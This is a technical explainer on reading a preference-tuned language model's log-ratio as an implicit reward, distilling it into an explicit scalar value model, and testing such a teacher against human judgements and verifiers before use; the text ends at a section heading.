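# Fitting an explicit value model to a language model's implicit reward, and using it to guide generation

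## Implicit and explicit reward models, and the reason to fit one to the other

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that should reflect how good the answer is. Developers use these numbers during training, to push a language model towards answers people like, and afterwards, to pick the best of several answers the finished model has written. Most reward models are neural networks trained specifically to score answers, which researchers call explicit reward models. But a language model that has gone through preference tuning (further training on judgements about which of two answers is better) also supplies an implicit reward model as a by-product. The implicit reward for an answer is measured by how much more probable the tuned model makes that answer than the untuned model did.

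One can train a separate scoring model, often a much smaller one, to rank answers in the same order as the implicit reward. The scoring model can then select or steer the output of a third language model, the base model, whose weights stay frozen. The reasons for doing this are mostly practical, but they depend on what an implicit reward contains, so the algebra comes first.

### Where the implicit reward comes from

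A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer y gives the probability of the whole answer given the prompt x, written π(y|x). π stands for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. The reference model, π_ref, is the language model before preference tuning, and the tuned policy, π, is the same model after it.

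Most preference tuning aims, directly or by a detour, at one objective. For each prompt, find the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward r of the answers the policy generates. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers; it is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The positive number β sets how strong the penalty is. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, even if that reward is far higher than the answer deserves.

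The optimum has an exact formula. Take the reference model's probabilities and multiply each one by exp(r(x,y)/β):

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible answers to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two policies:

r(x,y) = β·log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

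Substituting this expression for r in the objective shows that π_opt is the optimum. The π_ref terms cancel, which leaves β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π_opt). Only the KL term depends on the policy, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π equals π_opt. The remaining term, β·log Z(x), is therefore the highest value of the objective that any policy can reach on that prompt. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) credits the formula to reinforcement-learning work from 2008.

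### The constant that cancels

The implicit reward is the term β·log(π/π_ref), which anyone with both models can compute by running the answer through each of them. The other term, β·log Z(x), requires a sum over every text the model could write, which makes it impractical to compute (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*).

For comparing answers to one prompt, nobody needs it. Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it drops out of any difference:

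r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β·log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β·log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which made this trick famous, bases a tuning method (DPO) on the cancellation. It also proves that the cancellation loses nothing that matters for tuning. Two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt are equivalent in that they produce the same comparisons and the same optimal policy. Among all the rewards equivalent to a given one, exactly one has the form β·log(π/π_ref), and for that reward Z(x) equals 1.

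Because of the missing constant, ranking answers to different prompts by their implicit rewards mixes up the quality of the answer with the difficulty of the prompt. Suppose that two prompts each have one good answer with true reward 1 and one bad answer with true reward 0, and let β be 0.5. The reference model writes the good answer 90% of the time on the easy prompt and 10% of the time on the hard one. Then β·log Z(x) is about 0.95 for the easy prompt and 0.25 for the hard one, so the good answer has an implicit reward of about 0.05 on the easy prompt and 0.75 on the hard one. Within each prompt, the gap between good and bad is still exactly 1. The implicit reward measures improvement over the reference model, so a good answer gets a low score when the reference model was already likely to write it.

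So an implicit reward determines the ranking of responses to the same prompt and the relative sizes of the gaps between their scores, but it doesn't put scores for different prompts on a common scale. Even within a prompt, the size of the scores depends on β, which the publisher of a tuned model may not have disclosed. Since β is positive, a wrong guess rescales the scores without changing their order.

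### Four answers

Most of the later calculations can use one small example. Four answers to the same prompt have log-ratios (values of log(π/π_ref)) of 20, 10, 5 and −10, and β is 0.1. The last column shows the reward if β·log Z(x) were 3.

| Answer | Log-ratio | Implicit reward | Reward if β·log Z(x) = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 10 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| C | 5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| D | −10 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

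The order is A, B, C, D in either column, and A leads B by 1.0 in both.

A log-ratio of 20 means that the tuned policy makes answer A about 485 million times as probable as the reference model does. Small changes per token can add up to this, because the log-ratio of an answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. In a 200-token answer, a log-ratio of 20 averages 0.1 per token, an average rise of roughly 10% in token probability. Tuning made answer D about 22,000 times less probable.

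### Every policy is optimal for something

The log-ratio can be calculated for any policy π, however it was trained, and π is always optimal for the implicit reward that results. Substituting the reward β·log(π/π_ref) into the formula for the optimum gives back π, because the exponential and the logarithm cancel and Z(x) equals 1.

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) relies on this to treat any fine-tuned model as the result of reinforcement learning, however it was trained. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, use the same justification to take log-ratios from ready-made pairs of tuned and untuned models. An implicit reward can also be learned without preference data. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, derive ordinary supervised fine-tuning,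 in which a model imitates example answers, as a special case of learning an implicit reward of the same form.

Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so this optimality is not evidence that a policy is good. A model tuned on dialogue from pirate films is the exact optimum for a log-ratio reward that gives high scores to answers that sound like pirates. A botched training run has an implicit reward too. Rafailov and colleagues, who prove a token-by-token version of the result, concede that the reward matching an arbitrary language model "may not be smooth or well-behaved". The log-ratio would match the reward that the developers had in mind, up to the constant, only if training had reached the exact optimum. Real training runs fall short of it because they stop early, on limited data, with a model that cannot represent every distribution. The derivation therefore justifies reading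 the log-ratio as *a* reward, but only tests against human judgements or known correct answers can show whether people would agree with it.

### Explicit reward models and the Bradley–Terry model

An explicit reward model computes its score more directly. At each token of a prompt and answer, a language model computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Normally a final layer turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. An explicit reward model has a different final layer, a linear head, which multiplies the numbers in the last hidden state by learned weights and adds the results to get one score. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024), which proposes adding such a head to a model that can still generate text, compares three slightly different designs: using the hidden state as it is, passing it through one extra learned layer, and passing it through a slightly larger network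 block.

To train the head, developers need a link between scores and human choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it in terms of strengths: each item i has a hidden strength pᵢ > 0, and a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as the exponential of a reward turns this into

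P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the implicit rewards of the four answers were correct, people would choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 62% of the time, and A over D 95% of the time. These percentages depend on β. With the value of 0.01 that Wang and colleagues used in their DPO training, the same log-ratios would mean that people choose A over B only 52% of the time.

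Training then maximises the probability of the observed choices by minimising −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over pairs of a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. This loss trains an explicit reward model when r is the output of a linear head. When r is β·log(π/π_ref), it is the DPO loss, which trains a policy. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) stress in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that the two can share the same starting model, data and loss, and differ only in how they compute the score.

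Bradley–Terry only roughly describes how people choose. It gives each answer a single strength, so it can't represent a circle of preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), and it treats two camps of judges with opposite tastes as noise around an average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends using the model as a local approximation whose main merit is a simple loss. That loss keeps falling as the gap between two scores grows, so if every judge in the data picked the same answer of a pair, the best-fitting gap is infinite. Fisch and colleagues (2024) report in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that, in practice, DPO's implicit rewards tend to overfit and drift towards infinite size, and the probabilities of even the preferred answers sometimes go to zero.

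An explicit model trained this way still has the problem with different prompts. The loss contains only differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so adding any function of the prompt to all the scores leaves it unchanged. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) make the more general point in *Reward Bias Substitution* that comparisons identify a reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt. The requirement that probabilities sum to 1 fixes this shift in an implicit reward, but in an explicit reward it is an arbitrary result of the head's starting weights and the training run.

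### Rewards, values and what one does with them

A reward scores a finished answer. Steering a model while it is still writing requires a score for an unfinished answer. This score is called a value, and it is the average reward of the finished answers that a given policy would write from that point. Suppose that after some opening sentence the base model finishes with answer A (reward 2.0) half of the time and with answer D (reward −1.0) the other half. The value of the opening is then (2.0 − 1.0)/2 = 0.5. The same opening would have a higher value if a better policy finished the answer. A value model is a network that estimates this average. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that the usual training constrains only the total log-ratio over the whole answer, so the sum over the tokens written so far may not be a reliable value.

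Best-of-N selection needs only rewards. The base model writes N answers, the scorer rates each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer. With the four answers above, the user would receive A.

Guided decoding uses the scores while the text is being generated. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) distinguishes guidance of single tokens from guidance of longer steps, and Liu and colleagues use both. In the token-level version, the sampler multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate next token by exp(λ·V), where V is the value of the text with that token added and λ sets the strength of the guidance. Many papers also call this number β, but it is different from the β in the tuning objective. In the chunk-level version, the base model writes several short continuations, the scorer ranks them, and the base model continues from the best ones.

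A student that has learned only the teacher's ranking can fully replace the teacher for best-of-N and chunk-level selection, but only partly for token-level guidance. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so a student that gave the four answers 9, 8, 7 and 1 would do as well as the implicit reward. Token-level guidance depends on the gaps between scores, because it exponentiates them. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ. Lamparth and colleagues similarly note that, in training, multiplying a reward by c is equivalent to dividing β by c, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still lead to different policies.

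### Three ways to obtain an explicit scorer

The standard way to build an explicit reward model is to train it on preference labels. People, or a language model in their place, compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a linear head to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. The explicit models of Razin and colleagues and the heads in *Would I Lie To You?* were trained this way. The training target is as close to human judgement as the labels are, but the developer must have those labels.

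Targets can also come from an existing reward model. The developer uses it to score many answers, then trains a new network to predict the scores. Liu and colleagues build their explicit value model this way. At every token of an answer, the network predicts the score that a separate reward model gave to the finished text, and training minimises the squared error. For their experiments on film reviews and summaries, they first trained that reward model themselves on synthetic preferences. For a harder test of instruction-following, they used one of the best performers on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. The paper also uses log-ratios, from pairs of tuned and untuned models, to guide single tokens. The decoder uses both the log-ratio and the explicit value model, but neither is the training target for the other.

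The developer can instead train a new model to copy the log-ratio. For each prompt in a collection, the developer samples several answers, called a candidate pool. Each answer's label is β times the difference between its log-probabilities under the tuned policy and the reference model. The new model, which has a linear head, learns to reproduce the labels, or at least their order. After training, the two teacher models are no longer needed.

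An explicit model fitted to the log-ratio learns the log-ratio's errors and adds its own. If the original preference data are available, training on them directly is simpler. It may well give a better scorer too, since Razin and colleagues find that explicit models usually generalise better than implicit ones when both learn from the same comparisons. If a good public reward model already covers the task, such as the Skywork models that appear in the benchmark paper *RMGAP* (2026), the explicit model can be fitted to its scores instead, which other people have at least tested.

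Three circumstances favour copying the log-ratio, most strongly when they occur together. The first is that both checkpoints are available but the preference data are not. Developers often publish a model's weights from before and after tuning but keep the comparisons private, or a company may have lost the data behind a model it still runs. The pair of checkpoints is then the only remaining record of what the tuning favoured, and no public reward model will reproduce the particular preferences it instilled.

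Labels are also plentiful. A human comparison costs money and yields one bit, which records the preferred answer. Computing a log-ratio takes one pass through each of two models and gives a graded score to any answer to any prompt, including answers from the base model whose output the student will later score. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses the implicit reward of a DPO-tuned model to label new answers for further rounds of tuning, which produces another language model rather than a separate scorer.

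The last reason to fit a student is limited compute at the time of use. Scoring an answer by its log-ratio requires both the tuned policy and its reference model, as *RMGAP* describes, and both may be large. A student needs one pass through one model, possibly a far smaller one. This hardly matters to someone scoring a few thousand answers once, who can sensibly use the log-ratio directly. But it could decide whether the method is practical when every user question requires scoring sixteen candidates.

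### A gap in the literature

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published experiment that trains a scalar head to reproduce a log-ratio and reports how well the copy works, even though the idea looks natural. The most similar experiments each change one part of this method.

*Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) comes closest to fitting an explicit value model to an implicit reward. It tunes a small model on preferences, computes that model's log-ratio, and trains a larger model to match it by minimising the squared difference between the two log-ratios divided by the length of the answer. The target and the type of loss are right, but the larger model is trained to write better answers, and its score is still a log-ratio, which takes two large models to compute. The missing experiment would replace the larger model's log-ratio with the output of a linear head.

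In *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025) transfer preferences from a large model to a small one, which is the more useful direction for scoring with little compute. They take a value function from the large teacher model and use it as an extra reward when training the small student on preferences. The student is again a language model that learns to write better answers.

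Fisch and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting with an explicit reward model trained on preferences and tuning a language model until its log-ratio agrees with the explicit scores. They hoped to reduce the DPO overfitting described above by training the policy towards a finite reward gap instead of a win-or-loss label. Their work is relevant to fitting an explicit model to an implicit reward mainly as a warning about using a DPO-trained model as the teacher. If raw DPO log-ratios can grow without bound, a student trained to match their exact values will learn numbers that reflect overfitting more than quality.

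A linear head raises a problem that did not arise in any of these papers. When the student is a language model, its probabilities sum to 1, so its log-ratio obeys the same constraint as the teacher's on every prompt. A linear head has no such constraint, so to match the teacher's raw values it must also learn the prompt-dependent shift, which in the two-prompt example above was the difference between 0.05 and 0.75 for equally good answers. Learning that shift uses capacity without improving the ranking. This is one reason to consider training a small student, which has the least capacity to spare, only on the order of the answers in each pool.

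## Testing whether the implicit reward is worth copying

The value model learns any errors in the implicit reward, so it makes sense to test the implicit reward before using it to label thousands of answers. The test takes a few hundred comparisons and no training.

The implicit reward may not be worth copying. Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards usually generalise worse than explicit reward models trained on the same preference labels, and they traced much of the gap to implicit rewards depending more on the exact words of an answer.

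### What one training step does to other answers

A training step on a prompt x with preferred answer y_w and rejected answer y_l widens the gap between the two answers' scores, but it also changes the scores of answers outside the training data. Razin and colleagues freeze the part of the network that produces hidden states so that they can get exact formulas for this side effect. Training then changes only the explicit model's linear head and the language model's last layer, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary.

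For the explicit model, the score of some other answer ȳ to a prompt x̄ changes by

Δr(x̄,ȳ) = η·g·⟨h(x̄,ȳ), h(x,y_w) − h(x,y_l)⟩

Here h is the hidden state at the end of an answer, η is the learning rate, and g is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two hidden states point in similar directions. The score of ȳ therefore rises if its hidden state is more like the preferred answer's than the rejected one's. The words of ȳ affect its score only through the hidden state, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states.

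The implicit reward changes in a more complicated way. Every token of ȳ interacts with every token of the two training answers, and each interaction has a coefficient ρ. For a token a in ȳ and a token b in the preferred answer,

ρ = 1[a = b] − p(a) − q(b) + Σ_v p(v)·q(v)

The first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The model's next-token probabilities are p at the position of b and q at the position of a. The coefficient ρ multiplies the similarity of the hidden states at the two positions, so when ρ is negative, similar contexts lower the score of ȳ.

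Suppose that at both positions the model gives "yes" and "sure" a 40% probability each and spreads the rest thinly over many other tokens. The sum is then about 0.32. If the preferred answer contains "yes", the coefficient for another "yes" is 1 − 0.8 + 0.32 = 0.52, and for "sure" it is −0.8 + 0.32 = −0.48. The two words mean the same thing here, but this part of the update raises one and lowers the other by nearly as much. They compete because the probabilities at a position must sum to 1. Tokens in the rejected answer contribute with the opposite sign, so training can also raise the score of a bad answer that avoids the rejected answer's words.

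### A theorem about unseen words

Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. Their Theorem 2 assumes frozen hidden states, a small enough learning rate, and a training set that both kinds of model can fit perfectly. All training and test answers are one token long, and none of the test answers appeared as an answer in training.

Under these conditions the implicit reward has an accuracy of exactly 0.5 on the test pairs, no matter how long training lasts. The two answers in a training pair share a prompt, so the term that normalises the probabilities cancels out of the loss. Each training step therefore changes only the two rows of weights for those answers, and the rows for unseen tokens keep their initial values. As a result, any two unseen tokens have equal implicit rewards, and a tie counts as half correct.

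The explicit model does better if its hidden states separate good answers from bad ones. Training turns the linear head towards the direction that separates preferred from rejected training answers by the widest margin. After enough training, the model correctly ranks every test pair that this direction ranks correctly. The theorem gives no guarantee if the hidden states do not separate good answers from bad ones.

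Real answers are hundreds of tokens long and share most of their vocabulary with the training data, so accuracy is unlikely to fall to 0.5 in practice. The failure concerns new words and need not occur when only the prompts are new. Razin and colleagues cite a proof by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, implicit rewards can generalise well to unseen prompts when the answers are the same as in training.

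### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues trained all the weights in their experiments, which removes the assumption that hidden states are frozen. The simplest experiment used prompts from the Persona dataset, which ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. The preferred answers were four handwritten sentences of agreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected answers were four sentences of disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". The researchers built both kinds of reward model from four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Both kinds ranked these sentences perfectly, even for new prompts.

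The researchers then switched to new sentences with the same meanings, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models still had an accuracy of 1.0, but the accuracy of the implicit rewards fell to 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on new prompts. The implicit rewards put almost every pair in the wrong order, which fits the negative coefficients better than it fits the theorem's 0.5. Other learning rates, and values of β from 0.005 to 0.1, gave similar results. The test had only two new sentences on each side, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary paraphrases cause such errors.

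For a more realistic test, the researchers trained on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a chat dataset with preference labels from GPT-4, and separately on 1,000 pairs of solutions from the mathematics dataset RewardMATH. They used six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with three training runs for each. GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the UltraFeedback test answers. The table gives average accuracies.

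| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, new pairs | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased | 0.687 | 0.579 |
| UltraFeedback | The same, in French | 0.645 | 0.616 |
| UltraFeedback | The same, in Spanish | 0.662 | 0.612 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 0.594 | 0.593 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench, mathematics | 0.513 | 0.737 |
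| UltraFeedback | RewardBench, code | 0.754 | 0.830 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, new pairs | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench, mathematics | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench, code | 0.604 | 0.740 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | 0.487 | 0.475 |

Explicit models were clearly better on chat answers in every wording. Razin and colleagues attribute even the gap on unaltered test pairs to wording, since new answers express familiar kinds of content in different words. The chat results support this explanation less well than the Persona result does, because rewording did not widen the gap. Paraphrasing lowered the scores of both kinds of model by nearly the same amount, between 6 and 7 points, and translation lowered the explicit models' scores about three times as much as the implicit models' scores.

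When the test subject differed from the training subject, implicit rewards did as well as explicit ones or better. On code, they scored 8 points higher after chat training and 14 points higher after mathematics training. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. On chat after mathematics training, the two kinds nearly tied, with both slightly below chance.

The two results on RewardBench mathematics conflict, and neither is strong evidence. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga et al., 2025) reports that every correct solution in this test set puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, while every wrong solution puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats could cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. A scorer can therefore do well or badly on this set by reacting to the format, so the code results are better evidence in favour of implicit rewards.

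### Is the problem that generating is harder than checking?

An older explanation for the weakness of implicit rewards is that the same model has to both write correct answers and recognise them. Raising the implicit reward of a correct answer means making that answer more probable, so it might seem that the model has to learn to write correct answers before it can recognise them. For many tasks, writing a correct answer is much harder than recognising one.

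Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can score every correct answer higher than every wrong one by a margin δ, even though the model's total probability of writing a correct answer has grown by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If δ equals β, that limit is about 2.7. A model that originally found a correct answer once in a billion attempts could then rank perfectly and still succeed fewer than three times in a billion.

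They also tested the explanation on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but computer scientists believe finding one is hard in general. The training data were 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On new networks, the implicit reward scored the valid route higher 99.3% of the time, and the explicit model did so 98.0% of the time. The researchers also sampled a route from the implicit model for each training and test network, and none of these routes were valid.

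Although this task is small and artificial, it shows that an implicit reward can be used to check answers that its model cannot write. Tests on an 8-billion-parameter model also counted against two other explanations for the gap between the explicit and implicit rewards. The gap remained when the explicit head used the average of all the hidden states in the answer, and when the implicit reward left out the reference model.

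### Larger training sets and published models

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) had measured the same gap a year earlier but did not explain it. They trained explicit models and DPO policies on preference labels, using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The explicit model beat the implicit reward in 52% of comparisons on test data from the same source as the training data. On data from other sources, it did so in over 90% of comparisons, with an average lead of 3 percentage points and a maximum of 7.

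One exception was the 2-billion-parameter implicit reward trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. It scored about a point higher than the explicit model on two of the five outside datasets, and it averaged 60.1% on RewardBench, compared with 56.3% for the explicit model.

The near-draw on familiar data seems to contradict the 10-point gap that Razin and colleagues found on UltraFeedback. The most likely reason is the amount of training data. Razin and colleagues used about 2,000 UltraFeedback examples, while Lin and colleagues used roughly 100,000 and found a gap of zero to 3 points on that dataset. A larger training set contains more of the wordings that will turn up later. Developers of published models probably used far more than 2,000 comparisons, so anyone copying one of these models can probably expect a smaller gap too.

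Lin and colleagues also measured how a weaker teacher affects its student. They used each kind of reward to label new answers for two further rounds of DPO. The win rate against GPT-4, adjusted for answer length, rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with explicit labels and to 11.1% with implicit ones. These students were language models, but a scalar student would learn from the same sort of labels.

*RMGAP* includes results for two published 8-billion-parameter models from the Tulu 3 family, an explicit reward model and a DPO model. Each prompt in the benchmark comes with four answers in different styles, one of which is the right match. The explicit model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, and the DPO model's implicit reward ranked 55.4% correctly. They picked the right answer out of four 39.3% and 31.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The models may have been trained on different data,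 which makes this a weaker test of the scoring method, but it realistically shows what a developer gets by using a public DPO model as the teacher.

### Likelihood is not the implicit reward

One widely cited result is weaker evidence against implicit rewards than it sounds. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that most preference-tuned models had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common datasets. They counted a pair as correct when the tuned policy gave the preferred answer the higher probability. This measure ranks answers by likelihood, not by the log-ratio, because it leaves out the reference model. They state this explicitly and defend the choice because users receive samples from the policy itself.

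The two rankings can disagree even after perfect training. Chen and colleagues show that if a fraction α of raters prefer y_w, the ideal policy satisfies

π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x) = (π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))·(α/(1−α))^(1/β)

If α = 0.6, β = 0.1, and the reference model makes the rejected answer 100 times as probable as the preferred one, perfect training multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The rejected answer is still 1.7 times as probable, so the ranking by likelihood is wrong. But the implicit reward favours the preferred answer by 0.1·log(1.5¹⁰) = log 1.5, or about 0.4, which is exactly the gap at which 60% of people choose it under the Bradley–Terry model.

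Low accuracy when ranking responses by likelihood is therefore not evidence against a teacher. But a developer who leaves out the reference model to save a forward pass will copy the wrong ranking.

### Correlation with a verifier

In mathematics and programming, a program called a verifier can often check whether an answer is right, so one can measure whether correct answers get higher implicit rewards than wrong answers to the same question.

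Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, make this measurement as part of a training method. A language model, here called the learner, writes n answers to a mathematics problem, and a stronger model guides its training. Each answer i has a verifier reward Vᵢ and a summed log-ratio Dᵢ between the stronger model and a frozen reference. The correlation within the group is

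c = (1/n)·Σᵢ (Vᵢ − V̄)(Dᵢ − D̄)/(σ_V·σ_D)

where V̄ and D̄ are the group's averages and σ_V and σ_D its standard deviations. Subtracting the averages removes the unknown β·log Z(x), and dividing by the standard deviations removes β, so the result is comparable across prompts. The method pushes the learner further in the direction of the log-ratio where c is positive and in the opposite direction where it is negative. A learner with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 53.3% on eight mathematics benchmarks with this rule, 52.3% with the same push for every prompt, and 50.9% with ordinary distillation.

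Only the measurement matters for testing a teacher. The average c was positive throughout training, but individual values varied widely and some were negative. Much of this variation could be chance, because the groups had only four answers. Answers A to D from the earlier example have log-ratios of 20, 10, 5 and −10, so c is 0.81 if only A and B are correct and −0.81 if only C and D are. There are six ways to choose two correct answers out of four, so a worthless teacher would produce one of these two extremes on a third of prompts with two correct answers. Single values are therefore uninformative, unlike the average over several hundred prompts.

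The example also shows that c stays below 1 even when the teacher's order is perfect, because log-ratios vary among the correct answers while the verifier gives them all the same reward. If the student will learn only the order, a better measure is the share of correct–wrong pairs that the teacher ranks correctly. That share is three out of four when A and C are correct.

Neither measure can be computed for a prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong. About 65% of the groups of four answers were like this, and slightly fewer of the groups of eight. A test of a teacher therefore needs extra prompts to make up for the unusable ones, preferably prompts that the base model solves about half the time.

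The test must also use the right reference model, because the implicit reward defined earlier compares a tuned policy with the model it came from. Shi and colleagues studied agreement with a 4-billion-parameter teacher, but their reference was the 1.7-billion-parameter learner before training, so their log-ratio mixes the effect of tuning with every other difference between the two models.

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, give one example of each kind. Before any training, they sorted a learner's answers into ten groups by the average log-ratio per token between teacher and learner. In one case, the teacher had been tuned from the learner's starting model, so this average was a true implicit reward divided by answer length. The groups with higher averages had more correct answers, and their answers were shorter. In the other case, the teacher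 was Qwen3-4B and the learner was a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The group with the highest average contained long, repetitive answers, almost none of them correct.

After training on the second set of scores, the learner hit the length limit on 99.4% of its answers, and 38% were severely repetitive. Qwen3-4B hit the limit on only 2.1% of its answers, and none were severely repetitive. A model that writes well can therefore be bad at scoring another model's answers. The two cases differ in too many ways to show that the mismatched reference model caused the failure, but the sorting revealed the problem before training began.

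### Would a scalar head escape the problem?

Because the student is an explicit model, it might depend less than its teacher on a response's exact wording. No published experiment settles this. The following argument is an inference from the formulas of Razin and colleagues, who trained their explicit models on preference labels, not log-ratios.

Suppose the teacher wrongly gives "yes" a high score and "certainly" a low one. If the student's frozen hidden states for the two answers are nearly identical, a linear head on them can't give the answers very different scores, and will score both near the average. This averaging helps if the teacher's errors vary with the wording and mostly cancel. They would not have cancelled in the Persona experiment, because the implicit rewards ranked the familiar sentences correctly and the new ones backwards. Training on an equal mixture of the two might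 have taught a student almost nothing.

A student that trains all its weights can also change its hidden states until "yes" and "certainly" are far apart, which lets it copy the teacher's error exactly. More labels and a larger model make this easier. If this happens, a student that agrees slightly less with the teacher could score responses more accurately.

A linear head doesn't guarantee robustness either. Wu and colleagues tested an explicit model trained without log-ratios, and paraphrasing lowered its accuracy by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the type of prompt. Adding a penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently reduced the drop in accuracy from all kinds of rewording on difficult chat prompts from 16.6 to 8.7 points. It also lowered accuracy on the original prompts from 70.6% to 66.4%. The penalty needs no human labels, so a developer could add it when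 training a student on log-ratios.

One could test this by tuning a teacher with DPO and then training three models from the same starting point. The first would be an explicit value model trained on the preference pairs used to tune the teacher. The second would be an explicit value model trained on the teacher's log-ratios for a pool of sampled answers. The third would be a language model whose own log-ratio is fitted to the same labels as the second. The decisive test would compare the second and third models on paraphrased human preference pairs that the teacher ranks wrongly. If the second model ranks most of them correctly and the third does not, the value head has filtered out errors. If both repeat the teacher's mistakes, the labels are at fault.

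The experiment should be run both with and without paraphrases in the pool, since how well the pool covers the possible answers may affect the result. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* studies the reverse task, fitting a log-ratio to explicit scores, and proves that the result is optimal only if the training answers cover the possible answers sufficiently. A first version with the Persona sentences would need little compute, as Razin and colleagues ran theirs on a single GPU.

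### A procedure for testing a teacher

The developer starts with about 400 pairs of answers from the base model, because the student will rank that model's answers. People choose the better answer in each pair, and ideally they are people whose preferences the student should serve. The developer scores both answers with the tuned policy and its own reference model, then counts how often the answer with the higher log-ratio is the one people chose. With 400 pairs, an accuracy of 65% is uncertain by about 5 points in either direction. The developer should also test a good public reward model and a rule that always picks the longer answer on the same pairs, since a teacher that is no more accurate than the length rule adds nothing.

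The next test measures accuracy on paraphrased answers. Razin and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to reword both answers as much as possible while keeping their meaning. They checked 40 of the rewrites by hand and found 39 sound. The human choices still apply to the rewritten pairs, so the test needs no new comparisons. Accuracy on the paraphrases matters more than how far it drops from the original pairs, because explicit and implicit reward models lost about the same amount on UltraFeedback.

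For tasks with a verifier, the developer also samples eight or more answers to each of several hundred prompts of medium difficulty, computes the correlation between log-ratio and verifier score within each prompt, and averages the results. Sorting the answers by log-ratio and reading the top tenth takes an hour and can expose faults that averages miss, such as a high score for endless repetition. The developer should keep all results separate by subject, because the same teacher can be good on code and poor on chat.

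Nobody has published thresholds for this decision, so it is a matter of judgement. Copying the teacher is reasonable if the teacher does about as well as the public reward model on the human pairs, stays well above 50% on the paraphrases and has a clearly positive average correlation. If it passes only on some subjects, or does well until the wording changes, the developer can train the student on the teacher's log-ratios where the teacher is reliable and on new human pairs elsewhere, keeping the test pairs out of training.

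Developers should drop a teacher that scores close to chance on the human pairs, or whose correlation is near zero or negative. They should also drop one that clearly does worse than the public reward model, unless they want preferences that no public model has. In that case, the judges must hold those preferences, or the teacher will fail the test for behaving as intended.

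## Sampling candidate answers and labelling them with the implicit reward

Once a teacher has passed its tests, the developer can use it to automatically label pools of answers for the student. The developer still has to choose which model writes the answers, how to correct for length, and which comparisons to keep.

### From prompts to log-ratios

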